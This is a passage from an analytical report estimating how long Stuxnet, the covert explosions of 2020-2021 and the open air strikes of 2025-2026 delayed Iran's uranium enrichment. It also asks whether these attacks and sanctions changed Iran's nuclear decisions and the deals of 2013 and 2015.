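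| Source | Delay | Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langner | Two years | The nuclear programme as a whole | Judgement of the time needed for repairs |
| US officials, in Sanger | 18 months to two years | Progress towards being able to build weapons | Unpublished |
| The institute, in Dawn | Some for expansion, none for LEU | Machines installed, LEU stock | IAEA reports |
| Jones | None; four months at most | LEU production | IAEA reports |
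| Barzashka | None, perhaps a gain | Potential to make weapons | IAEA reports |
| Lindsay | A temporary slowdown | Rate of enrichment | IAEA reports, the institute, press |
| Slayton | Under three months | The nuclear programme as a whole | Analysis of the public record |

Everyone who based an estimate on the inspection reports concluded that the delay was months or less. The two-year estimates come from a repair schedule and from officials who keep their method secret. Aanonsen (2025) warns in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that the whole record of the operation rests on opaque and selectively available sources. That is a good reason to check what can be learned about the delay from the IAEA's numbers alone.

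### Counting the lost output

The simplest way to estimate the delay is from the share of the plant's machines that broke. Six cascades, or 984 machines, made up 11 per cent of the 8,692 installed. If they were missing for six months and the plant's output fell in proportion, Iran lost about 0.7 months of production. But many of the installed machines were idle, so a better comparison is with the 30 cascades that were enriching at the end of May 2009. Six cascades were a fifth of those, which makes the loss 1.2 months.

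But six months is too short, because the number of cascades enriching uranium began to fall in the summer of 2009 and did not recover until the autumn of 2010. The table combines cascade counts from Albright and colleagues and from Jones with Jones's production figures for roughly the three months before each count. Jones gives kilograms of uranium, while other writers give the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that contains it, so their figures are about 50% higher.

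| Inspection | Cascades enriching | Shortfall from 30 | LEU made per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2009 | 30 | 0 | 53 kg |
| 12 August 2009 | 28 | 2 | 57 kg |
| 2 November 2009 | 24 | 6 | 57 kg |
| 31 January 2010 | 23 | 7 | 78 kg |
| 24 May 2010 | 24 | 6 | 81 kg |
| 28 August 2010 | 23 | 7 | 80 kg |
| 5 November 2010 | 29 | 1 | 91 kg |

If the number of cascades changed steadily between inspections, the shortfall adds up to about 86 cascade-months, where one cascade-month is the work of one cascade for one month. A plant with 30 cascades does that much work in 2.9 months. This estimate is close to Slayton's figure and below Jones's ceiling of four months, which assumed that the full shortfall lasted for a year and a half. The 2.9-month estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the machines that went out of service seem to have been worse than the rest.

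Jones and Barzashka saw no delay because of the figures in the last column. The plant made about 40 per cent more LEU in early 2010 than in the autumn of 2009, with fewer cascades working. Output per machine may have risen partly because the weakest machines had gone, but removing weak machines cannot raise a plant's total output, so the machines that kept running must have been producing more.

The worm may still have reduced Iran's output. If the improvement would have happened without the breakages, six more cascades would have benefited from it, and Iran would have made even more LEU. Rising production is evidence that Stuxnet did not cripple the plant, but it doesn't show how fast production would have risen without the worm. Jones's argument holds in full only if the breakages caused the improvement, for instance because operators learned to run the remaining machines better while searching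 for faults. In that case the worm might even have sped up enrichment, which is the strongest form of Barzashka's claim. No published evidence settles whether the breakages caused the improvement.

The baseline may also be too low. Earlier versions of the worm could already have been slowing the plant in 2009, and output per centrifuge was poor that year. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, put it at 0.7 to 0.8 SWU a year in mid-2008, between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of 2009, and about 0.9 in early 2010. If sabotage caused the whole gap between 2009 and 2010, the plant would otherwise have made about 75 per cent more LEU in 2009, an extra 490 kilograms or so. Making that much at the production rate of late 2010 would take a little over five months. Adding the delay from the missing cascades brings the total to eight or nine months.

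This upper limit is generous because Iran was starting up hundreds of new machines in that period, and new cascades perform badly at first. Even so, it is half the longest delay that the American officials claimed.

### The expansion that did not happen

A two-year delay in the stock of low-enriched uranium would mean that Iran had failed to make 24 months' worth, or about 2,000 kilograms. To prevent that much production, sabotage would have had to stop 30 cascades completely for two years. The plant made only 2,152 kilograms in its first three and a half years, up to October 2010. So anyone who defends the two-year figure has to argue that Iran would have built or started many more centrifuges if not for the worm.

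There is some evidence that Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment. According to the IAEA (2010), Iran planned eight modules of 18 cascades for the first hall at Natanz, which would have held about 23,600 machines. NPEC's *Iran Now on the Brink of Acquiring the Bomb* reports that Iran had put centrifuges in three of the modules and was working on two more. In February 2011 still only three modules contained machines, according to the IAEA (2011), and in October 2011 Albright and Walrond reported that the number of machines installed had levelled off at about 8,000. By February 2013 the number had reached 12,500, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Says Iran Installing New Nuclear Equipment, U.S. Says Such Step 'Provocative'* (2013).

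From early 2008 to November 2009, Iran installed an average of about 270 machines a month. At that pace, it would have had 12,500 around the beginning of 2011, roughly two years earlier than it did. The official estimate may rest on such a projection. But installation had already slowed to perhaps 120 machines a month by the autumn of 2009. At that slower pace, Iran would have reached 12,500 in the middle of 2012, which reduces the estimated delay to about eight months.

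Both figures reflect everything that slowed the expansion, including causes other than sabotage. Replacing the 984 lost machines would take about four months at 270 a month, or eight months at 120. Iran had 6,724 centrifuges enriching or ready to enrich at the end of January 2010, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (2010). By 28 August, all 54 cascades in the three modules were in place again, one more than before the breakages, according to the IAEA (2010). Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) also describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the lost ones. The repairs therefore took about seven months, which is within the estimated range, and the lost machines cannot explain why the plant stayed at about 8,000 centrifuges through most of the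 following year.

New attacks might explain the standstill of 2011, but no published evidence connects it with fresh damage. Sanger's sources say that further versions of the worm followed its discovery, and in November 2010 Iran stopped enriching at the whole plant without giving a reason, though for no more than a week. The operators may have hesitated to expand because they feared that the computers were still infected, which would count as a delay even without new damage.

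Poor performance explains more of Iran's lost enrichment than the breakages do. Albright and Walrond found that in 2011 the plant needed 5,860 centrifuges to make as much LEU as 4,820 would have made a year earlier. Iran was therefore losing the work of about 1,000 machines, as many as it had lost in the breakages, and over a longer period. Many of the centrifuges were almost five years old, and the section that had suffered most in 2009 performed worse than the rest even after Iran restarted it. Sabotage may have contributed too, since centrifuges that survived a strain on their rotors could have worn out sooner. But Iran had struggled with the IR-1 design long before the worm, and Albright and Walrond thought the design's faults alone made a plant with tens of thousands of IR-1s unlikely.

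Sanctions had also left Iran short of maraging steel, a very strong alloy it needed for the bellows in each rotor. A shortage makes sabotage more effective, because replacing a broken centrifuge uses up parts that could have gone into an additional one. Iran still installed some 4,500 more centrifuges between late 2011 and early 2013, so it had not run out of steel for good, and the loss of 1,000 machines was not permanent. The shortage delayed expansion by an unknown number of months, and would have done so without the worm.

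Installing another thousand centrifuges would not have produced more LEU, because Iran already had thousands sitting idle. When the breakages began, it was enriching in 24 of its 53 cascades and had never run the newest module. Even in 2011, after the worm was exposed, it ran only about 6,000 of its 8,000 machines. The bottleneck was getting machines to run reliably. The worm affected that for about a year and a half, and the table above shows the results.

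### How late each milestone was

Stuxnet most likely delayed Iran's accumulation of low-enriched uranium by one to three months. The delay could be zero if the operators learned from the breakages or if a bad batch of centrifuges caused them, and it could be as long as eight or nine months if sabotage caused all of the plant's poor performance in 2009. Stuxnet directly set back the number of centrifuges installed by four to eight months. That setback could be two years, but only if Iran would otherwise have kept building at its fastest pace without being slowed by bad centrifuges or the lack of steel.

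If Stuxnet caused a longer delay, it could only have been in the introduction of more advanced centrifuges. Iran began installing these at Natanz in February 2013, and might have done so sooner if its engineers had not spent 2010 looking for faults in the old ones. But Albright and Walrond report that sanctions also delayed the new models, and nobody has published a schedule against which to measure a delay.

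The worm probably delayed a bomb less than it delayed anything else. Jones estimates that Iran needed 1,900 kilograms of LEU to make the uranium for one weapon. Iran passed that mark in August 2010 and might have passed it around May without the worm. He estimates that enriching the material further would then have taken two and a half months, while making the weapon's mechanical parts could have taken most of a year. Unless Iran already had those parts, the uranium would have been ready before them even with the three-month delay, so the worm would not have delayed the bomb.

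## How long explosions and air strikes delayed Iran's programme from 2020 to 2026

After Stuxnet, attackers turned to explosives. Between 2020 and 2026 they hit a centrifuge assembly hall, a power supply, a parts workshop and finally the enrichment plants. No government admitted to the first three attacks when they happened, while Israel and the United States carried out the later ones openly. The attacks therefore allow a comparison of deniable and open force against the same programme.

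### The assembly hall, July 2020

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. The blast destroyed nearly three-quarters of the main hall, according to Iran International's *Natanz nuclear site explosion was much more severe than initially reported*. In *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) judged from satellite images taken two and three days after the blast that the damage was likely irreparable.

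Rouhi (2020), in *Explosion at Natanz*, collected the first estimates. Iranian officials expected production of advanced centrifuges to be delayed by several months, while outside experts expected a delay of one or two years. The Institute for Science and International Security considered the hall at Natanz Iran's only site for mass assembly of centrifuges, with a capacity of several thousand a year, and thought replacing it would take at least a year. Takeyh, in *Did Iran Suffer a Nuclear Setback?*, estimated a delay of up to two years in bringing thousands of advanced centrifuges into operation. By April 2021, IranWire was citing an earlier *New York Times* estimate that the whole nuclear programme would need two years to return to full operation, which is a much larger claim than a delay to advanced centrifuges. The hall enriched no uranium, so losing it did not slow the centrifuges that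 were already running.

Two years later, the longer estimates looked about right. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, found that Iran had opened a temporary workshop in April 2021, which they thought could assemble between a few hundred and several hundred centrifuges a year. An Iranian law required 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced model, by late 2021, but Iran had installed about 545 by late May 2022. The permanent replacement was still under construction in a tunnel under a mountain, and American officials did not expect it to open in 2022 or 2023.

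The explosion explains only part of that delay. Iran's parliament set the target five months after the explosion, and the target reflected what it wanted rather than what the old hall would have produced. Engineers were also still changing the IR-6 design, apparently because of trouble with its bellows. Part of the delay also came from Iran's decision to protect the new hall from another attack by building it in a tunnel, which presumably took longer than the larger shed a spokesman had first promised.

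### The power supply and the parts workshop, 2021

On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground centrifuges at Natanz. *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage* (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021) cites intelligence officials who said that the explosion had destroyed the plant's internal power system and that restoring production could take at least nine months. Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement, but the officials said privately that it was involved. Janes repeated the estimate as "up to" nine months, not "at least" nine. Iranian officials denied that the plant had lost much capacity.

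Inspectors were still counting cascades, so outsiders could soon check both versions. Murphy (2021), in *Iran Fails to Explain Uranium Traces Found at Several Sites*, reported that 20 cascades were enriching on 24 May, against 35 to 37 before the explosion. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) inferred that the attack had destroyed 15 of the 30 IR-1 cascades and three of the six cascades of a newer model. JINSA, a pro-Israel think tank in Washington, counted about 5,000 IR-1s offline and put the delay at almost two months, according to JNS. The two counts are compatible, because 15 cascades hold about 2,500 centrifuges and the plant had roughly 5,000 IR-1s in total. The blackout probably stopped all the IR-1s and destroyed half of them.

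In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) found from the next set of inspection figures that 36 cascades were enriching again by 25 August. Recovery had taken four and a half months, half the minimum that the intelligence officials had given. Iran had plenty of spares. The Jerusalem Post put the number of IR-1s in storage at about 13,000, and the 2015 nuclear deal had required Iran to store such machines instead of running them.

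The plant kept running at reduced output during the repairs, so it lost less than four and a half months of production. If 20 cascades ran from the day of the explosion until 24 May, and the number then rose steadily to 36, the plant lost the equivalent of 40 days of full production. If it instead restarted from zero and rose steadily to 20 cascades by 24 May, the loss was 52 days. Both figures are close to JINSA's.

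The explosion had a smaller effect on breakout time, and the effect did not last. In May the institute estimated the shortest breakout time at 2.3 months and calculated that it would have been 1.75 months without the explosion, a delay of about two and a half weeks. By the end of August the estimate had fallen to one month, because Iran had restored its cascades and enlarged its stocks of 20 and 60 per cent enriched uranium. Iran had begun enriching to 60 per cent six days after the explosion.

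The loss of the assembly hall in the 2020 explosion seems to have affected how Iran recovered from the April 2021 explosion. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that within days of the April explosion, Iran said it would install four more cascades of an advanced centrifuge, the IR-4, at Natanz. Four months later it had not started installing them and had refilled the plant mainly with old machines. Albright and Burkhard attribute the IR-4s' delay to the 2020 explosion.

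The third deniable attack, in June 2021, hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. There seems to be no public estimate of the delay it caused. Natanz recovered that summer using stored centrifuges, so its recovery is weak evidence about the supply of new ones. The damage to monitoring is better documented. Iran showed inspectors four of their surveillance cameras from the site, one destroyed and another badly damaged. Albright and colleagues report that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

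### The open strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days from 13 June 2025. Near the end, the United States dropped its largest bunker-busting bombs on sites that included Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. President Trump called Iran's enrichment facilities "completely and totally obliterated" and, according to Fortune (2025), said that Iran would never rebuild. But an American official told NPR (2025) that an early intelligence assessment had found only "limited" damage to the critical infrastructure at Fordow.

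The early assessment, by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), estimated the setback at months. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that compares the first estimates, notes that the DIA had little information and expressed low confidence. The DIA thought some centrifuges had survived. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought this "extremely unlikely", since centrifuges are delicate and the bombs were very large. Israeli officials believed the strikes had buried the enriched uranium, but Grossi suspected Iran had moved it beforehand.

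CSIS calculated breakout times for two cases. If Iran could still reach its enriched uranium and had thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere, it would need about six weeks to set up nine cascades of IR-6 machines, then five to ten days to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. CSIS rounds this to one to three months. If Iran had lost its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, it would have to start again from low-enriched uranium, which would take at least 6 to 12 months. CSIS allows six months to a year for rebuilding capacity, 10 to 12 weeks for setting up the cascades and one or two months for enriching, which would total 9 to 17 months if none of these steps overlapped.

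Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to finish a bomb, including the time to build the weapon. After the strikes, they later settled on nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The strikes had thus added about six months, which is well short of obliteration and fairly close to what the DIA had said in the first week.

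### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. They declared that one of their aims was to prevent an Iranian bomb, but the American strikes concentrated on conventional forces, arms factories and Iran's leadership, while Israel hit several nuclear sites. After two months the American estimate was still nine months to a year. Arab News reports two explanations: the campaign had other priorities, and the June 2025 strikes had left few major nuclear targets that bombers could easily and safely destroy.

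Other estimates are much longer. In June 2026, when the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war, the military commentator Ben-Yishai put the delay to the nuclear programme at three to five years, relying on experts who asked not to be named (*What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, 2026). American strikes were under way again in July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

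Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that officials and experts thought the programme had been significantly slowed but not eliminated. In November Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for more than forty years, doubted that the damage would delay the programme by more than another two or three years. He told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that Iran still had all the people and knowledge it needed and most if not all of the equipment.

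| Attack | Source | Estimated effect | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, assembly hall | Iranian officials, in Rouhi | Several months' delay | Production of advanced centrifuges |
| | The institute, in Rouhi | At least a year | Replacing the building |
| | Takeyh | Up to two years' delay | Thousands of advanced centrifuges in operation |
| April 2021, power supply | Intelligence officials, in Fassihi and colleagues | At least nine months | Restoring output at Natanz |
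| | JINSA, in JNS | Almost two months' delay | Iran's "nuclear clock" |
| | Institute for Science and International Security | 2.3 months instead of 1.75 | Breakout time |
| June 2021, Karaj | None known | | |
| June 2025, open strikes | DIA, in CSIS | Months | Setback to the programme |
| | CSIS | Now 1–3 months, or at least 6–12 without the stock | Breakout time |
| | US intelligence, in Arab News | 9–12 months instead of 3–6 | A finished bomb |
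| 2026 war | US intelligence, in Arab News | No change by May | A finished bomb |
| | Ben-Yishai | Three to five years' delay | The programme as a whole |
| | Asculai, in Cohen | Perhaps no more than two or three further years | The programme as a whole |

### Who made the estimates

First estimates tend to err in the direction that suits whoever gives them. Officials on the attacking side said one recovery would take at least nine months, but it took four and a half. Trump announced destruction that his own intelligence agencies did not find. Iranian officials erred the other way about the assembly hall, predicting a recovery in several months that was still incomplete after two years. Estimates from people with less at stake, even early ones, fit the later evidence better. The institute's estimate of a year or more for the hall and JINSA's estimate of two months for the blackout were both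 consistent with it, although neither organisation is neutral about Iran. The DIA belonged to the attacking side, but its low estimate embarrassed the president it served, which is some reason to trust it.

The estimates for 2026 are harder to rank because they measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild an enrichment industry with tens of thousands of machines and still be able to make one bomb within a year, so estimates of three to five years and nine to twelve months could both be right. The American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so was up to a year in the summer of 2025 and again in May 2026. This suggests that Iran had made little progress back towards a bomb in the ten months between, but analysts can't tell from the estimate whether the damage or Iran's own choice held Iran back.

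### Machines, material and knowledge

All these attacks destroyed buildings and machines, but none is known to have destroyed much of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms (970 pounds) of it when the bombing began in June 2025, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. CSIS estimates that if Iran still has this stock, the damage to its enrichment plants lengthened breakout from a week or two to between one and three months. Losing the stock as well would add at least another five to nine months, more than the damage to the plants did.

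The uranium is hard to reach from the air. Iran stores it as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Ynet cites an estimate by the institute that 265 to 287 kilograms lie buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 more at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. American planners did not expect their largest bomb to penetrate the deepest tunnels at Isfahan, according to the leaked DIA assessment, so the United States fired only cruise missiles at the site. In 2026 American officials considered sending in ground troops to fetch the cylinders. American agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the cylinders through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant watch.

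Analysts disagree about how much expertise Iran has lost. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, the institute's head, thinks their deaths have made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Reuters. Asculai thinks Iran still has all the personnel it needs. Both may be partly right. Iran has run centrifuges for some twenty years and has many engineers who can do that work, but far fewer have worked on warheads, and Iran has never tested one. The killings may therefore delay building a weapon more than enriching uranium.

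### Deniable and open force compared

The open air strikes did far more damage than the covert sabotage, but the delays were not in proportion to the damage. The sabotage of April 2021 broke about half the cascades in one plant, while the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The deniable attack on the assembly hall held back Iran's advanced centrifuges for about two years, because Iran had only one such hall. Iran lost less than two months of output in the April 2021 blackout, because it had thousands of spare centrifuges. The 2025 strikes left Iran about six months further from a bomb, and the second open campaign, though longer, had added nothing to that delay by May 2026.

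For a state that wants only to delay a bomb, deniable sabotage therefore compares better with bombing than one might guess from pictures of ruined buildings. It also had much less harmful side effects. None of the three deniable attacks started a war, whereas in 2026 Iran choked off the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. But sabotage never came close to shutting down all enrichment, and the open strikes may have done so. The breakout time gained through sabotage disappeared within a few months as Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew. If Iran had lost all three plants in 2021, when it held only a few kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, the delay would probably have been much longer than in 2025.

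### Estimating without inspectors

The IAEA's regular counts during the Stuxnet years narrowed estimates of the delay to a few months. Since then, outsiders have become unable to monitor one part of the programme after another.

Inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuge production first. Iran stopped giving them their monitoring data in February 2021, so two months later they could not count the centrifuges that Iran took out of storage to repair Natanz. Albright and colleagues point out that this number would have been the best evidence of how many centrifuges the explosion there destroyed. Inspectors were also missing the recordings from the wrecked camera at Karaj, and in June 2022 Iran removed cameras from the places where it made and assembled centrifuges.

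These gaps made the estimates of 2025 much less certain. CSIS's shortest breakout time assumes that Iran had thousands of hidden centrifuges. If it had none, it would have to build about 1,500 for the nine cascades. That alone would take 15 to 20 months at the 75 to 100 a month that CSIS assumes for a damaged industry. Breakout could therefore take one month or well over a year, depending on how many uncounted centrifuges Iran had made.

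Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms for the uranium stock dates from the day the bombing began, and the agency says it cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Roughly 40 kilograms would be enough for one bomb, so an error of a tenth in the estimate would amount to about one bomb's worth of uranium.

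Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in the same tunnels as much of the uranium. If it contained nine working cascades of IR-6 machines, Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in five to ten days, and most of the delay that analysts attribute to the strikes would not exist. If the plant is empty or has collapsed, the longer estimates of the delay are more plausible.

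The governments of the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access on 19 November, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). If Iran agrees, inspectors can weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges that it shows them, but they would have no recordings from which to work out how many more centrifuges it has made since 2021.

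## Whether the attacks changed what Iran decided

Iran could lose thousands of centrifuges and still want its programme as much as before. It could also decide to cut back without losing any. A change in its decision could take three forms. Iran might slow down by choice, leaving machines idle that it could have run. It might bargain, accepting limits in return for something it wanted. Or it might give up an aim altogether, such as the option of building a bomb. Governments often bargain over a programme to keep part of it, so a deal does not prove a government has given up its aim.

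The best evidence of a changed decision is unused capacity, and Iran provided an example in 2003, years before Stuxnet. It had a secret plan, called AMAD, to build five nuclear warheads, and builders had nearly finished a tunnel complex for casting the uranium cores. That autumn Iran's leaders, fearing that the United States might invade Iran after Iraq, ordered a halt, and nobody moved the equipment in. Nobody had attacked the tunnels, so Iran left them empty by choice. But *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) uses Iranian files that Israel stole in 2018 to show that the leaders also ordered the work hidden. Iran continued some of the research openly under civilian labels and some of it in secret, so it had slowed down but kept the option of a bomb.

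### The deals of 2013 and 2015

The strongest case that pressure changed Iran's decisions rests on two agreements. In the interim deal of November 2013, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent, dilute its uranium already enriched to 20 per cent and install no new centrifuges. In return it got access to $7 billion of its frozen money. In July 2015 it reached a full deal with the United States, Russia, China and three European powers. Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and admit inspectors to its whole supply chain, and the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions.

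Under the 2015 deal, Iran dismantled several times as many centrifuges as Stuxnet had broken, and it could have kept most of them. Iran chose to slow down, and it did so as part of a bargain. It is much less clear that it gave up an aim, because it kept about 5,000 centrifuges enriching and everything its engineers had learned. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iran's nuclear strategy in the recent regional conflict, describes its policy since 2003 as hedging, which means developing the ability to build a bomb without building one. By that account, the deal moved Iran further from a bomb but arguably did not end the hedging.

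If the attacks had persuaded Iran to slow down, the growth in its low-enriched uranium should have levelled off before the interim deal, but it did not. According to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Iran's low-enriched uranium grew nearly tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. During those years Iran suffered Stuxnet, the killing of at least four nuclear scientists and tightening sanctions.

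However, the growth does not rule out coercion, because a government that expects to bargain may first build up its stock so that it has more to trade. Trita Parsi, an analyst who interviewed Iranian officials, thinks Iran expanded deliberately to show that pressure would fail unless the West also made concessions. The Cato commentary goes further and suggests that the cyberattacks spurred Iran to raise production, but this is doubtful because output was already climbing in early 2010, before Iran or anyone else knew about the worm.

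### Sanctions, an election and the right to enrich

Sanctions fit the timing of the deals better than the other pressures on Iran did. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iran's central bank lost access to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. Crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and inflation reached 40 per cent. In the summer of 2012 American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman. A year into these secret talks, just after Iran's election of June 2013, a paper from The Washington Institute, another think tank, still found "no sign yet" that sanctions were affecting Iran's nuclear calculations.

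The winner of that election, Hassan Rouhani, had promised to seek relief from sanctions. He told voters that it was good to have centrifuges spinning, provided that people's lives were spinning too. The interim deal came five months after the election. But the Oman talks had begun under his hardline predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, so the election better explains how quickly the bargaining moved than why it began.

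The United States also changed its position. For years it had insisted that Iran stop enriching, but in August 2013 it offered to consider very limited enrichment under close monitoring. Pauly thinks this mattered less than it seems, because Western offers had hinted at some enrichment since 2006. Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official, told him that Iran had "pocketed" the point long before. The concession probably mattered more than Pauly thinks. The 2006 offer still required Iran to suspend enrichment first, so it was a smaller concession than the 2013 offer. Much of the evidence here also comes from former Obama officials, who have a reason to prefer an account in which Iran, rather than their own side, gave way.

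His own explanation is that Iran conceded once it believed that conceding would end the pain. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a coercer's threats more convincing tend to make its promise of relief less convincing. American negotiators tried to make their promise more convincing by separating the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and terrorism. They also agreed a law with Congress that let Obama waive sanctions unless two-thirds of both chambers opposed him. They held Israel back from bombing, partly by refusing to supply the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it wanted.

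Later events support this explanation. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions. By 2020 Iran was exporting less than half a million barrels of oil a day, under half its lowest level before the 2015 deal. This time Iran expanded enrichment, so severe economic pain was evidently not enough by itself to make it accept limits. The comparison is imperfect, because Trump's government also demanded far more than Obama's had, and Iran might have refused those demands whatever relief it expected.

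### What sabotage could have added

During the final talks, American officials told the public that sanctions had brought Iran to the table, but in private they gave sabotage some of the credit, calling it "the other big stick", according to Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*, a reprinted *New York Times* report. They saw it as a way to slow Iran down and to signal that the United States had other means of dealing with the programme. The sabotage continued as diplomacy began. Iran had ordered strong aluminium tubing for its centrifuges, and American agents substituted a weaker grade that would have torn apart at full speed. The Iranians noticed in late 2012, before they had installed any.

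The same report gives a good reason to doubt that sabotage worked as coercion. A senior official, asked whether the sabotage would end if Iran signed a deal, answered "Probably not". Iran could get sanctions lifted by accepting a deal, but it had little reason to think that a deal would stop the sabotage, so the sabotage gave it little reason to accept one. The negotiators evidently considered the problem, since an annex to the 2015 agreement provided for training to help Iran protect its nuclear sites against sabotage, but offering that training did not amount to a promise to stop.

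Some analysts thought sabotage was making a deal less likely. Maher (2012), in *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program*, thought its purpose was to gain time for sanctions and diplomacy. He concluded that it had become "increasingly ineffective, self-defeating, and counterproductive" and would make compromise harder by deepening suspicion on both sides. Ratner, who had served in Obama's State Department, made the milder claim in *The U.S.-Iran Covert War* that covert action was unlikely to compel Iran to meet its obligations.

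The interim deal came the year after Maher's paper, so the suspicion cannot have prevented a compromise. It may still have delayed one, or made the terms worse for one side. Supporters of sabotage can argue that Iran negotiated the deal because it expected more machines to fail. The deal fits either view, since nobody can observe the negotiations that would have taken place without the attacks.

Iran's earlier offers weaken the case that the attacks changed its decision. In 2003, with only 164 centrifuges running, it reportedly proposed to accept intrusive inspections if the United States ended its hostile policy. In 2010, with Turkey and Brazil as intermediaries, it agreed to send low-enriched uranium abroad. Stuxnet was still unknown at the time, as the Cato Institute points out, so Iran was willing to bargain before it knew of the most famous attack on its programme. The 2003 offer may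 not have been sincere. It also came just after the invasion of Iraq, so it hardly shows that Iran was immune to pressure, but the pressure that year was an open threat of war rather than sabotage.

Sabotage was probably a minor source of direct pressure for the deals, but secret action may have helped more indirectly, in ways that did not depend on Iran fearing for its centrifuges. The cyberattacks were partly meant to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz, and Pauly argues that Iran made its concessions only after an Israeli strike had become unlikely. Spying also helped. American intelligence agencies already knew so much about AMAD that the negotiators did not need to extract a confession, so Iran could accept limits without revealing new offences for which others might punish it.

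### Expansion after the attacks of 2020 and 2021

On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had directed AMAD, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran enacted a law that ordered enrichment to 20 per cent, set the advanced-centrifuge targets that Iran later missed, and required restrictions on inspectors unless sanctions relief came soon. Rouhani's government objected that the law would damage diplomacy. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and restricted inspectors in February.

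If Fakhrizadeh's killing was meant to make Iran more cautious, it failed, and it seems to have strengthened the politicians who least wanted a deal. But legislators had drafted the bill before he died, and its stated purpose was to get sanctions lifted. His death probably affected how fast the bill passed more than what it contained.

The move to 60 per cent enrichment may be a clearer case of an attack changing what Iran decided, though the change was the opposite of what a coercer would have wanted. Iran announced the move two days after the explosion at Natanz in April 2021 and began within the week. Rouhani publicly called it an answer to the attackers' malice. Someone had to order this step, whereas output rose in 2010 because the machines were running better.

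Even so, the explosion may have been only the occasion for Iran's move to 60 per cent enrichment. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had said in February that Iran might go to 60 per cent if the country needed it. Pauly treats enrichment to both 20 and 60 per cent as part of Iran's response to the sanctions Trump had restored, and thinks that Iran chose reversible steps to create pressure of its own. Talks on reviving the 2015 deal had opened in Vienna a few days before the explosion, and Iran continued them afterwards. By June the two sides had settled most of the technical questions, and the main obstacle was Iran's demand for a guarantee that no later American president would withdraw again. Because Iran kept negotiating, its move to 60 per cent is weak evidence that it had decided to build a bomb.

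Iran's other responses had less to do with enrichment. After the attack on the Karaj workshop in June 2021, Iran kept inspectors from replacing their cameras there until December because it suspected saboteurs had used the cameras. After Stuxnet, it carried out cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The attacks on Iran thus led to retaliation and weakened the monitoring that outsiders relied on to judge Iran's intentions.

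### Whether war has hardened Iran's wish for a weapon

Iranian officials used to play down any interest in nuclear weapons and cite a religious ruling by Khamenei that forbade them. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* says that during the conflict that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, they threatened for the first time to build a weapon if their enemies crossed certain lines. They hoped the threat would protect Iran's most important sites, especially the nuclear ones.

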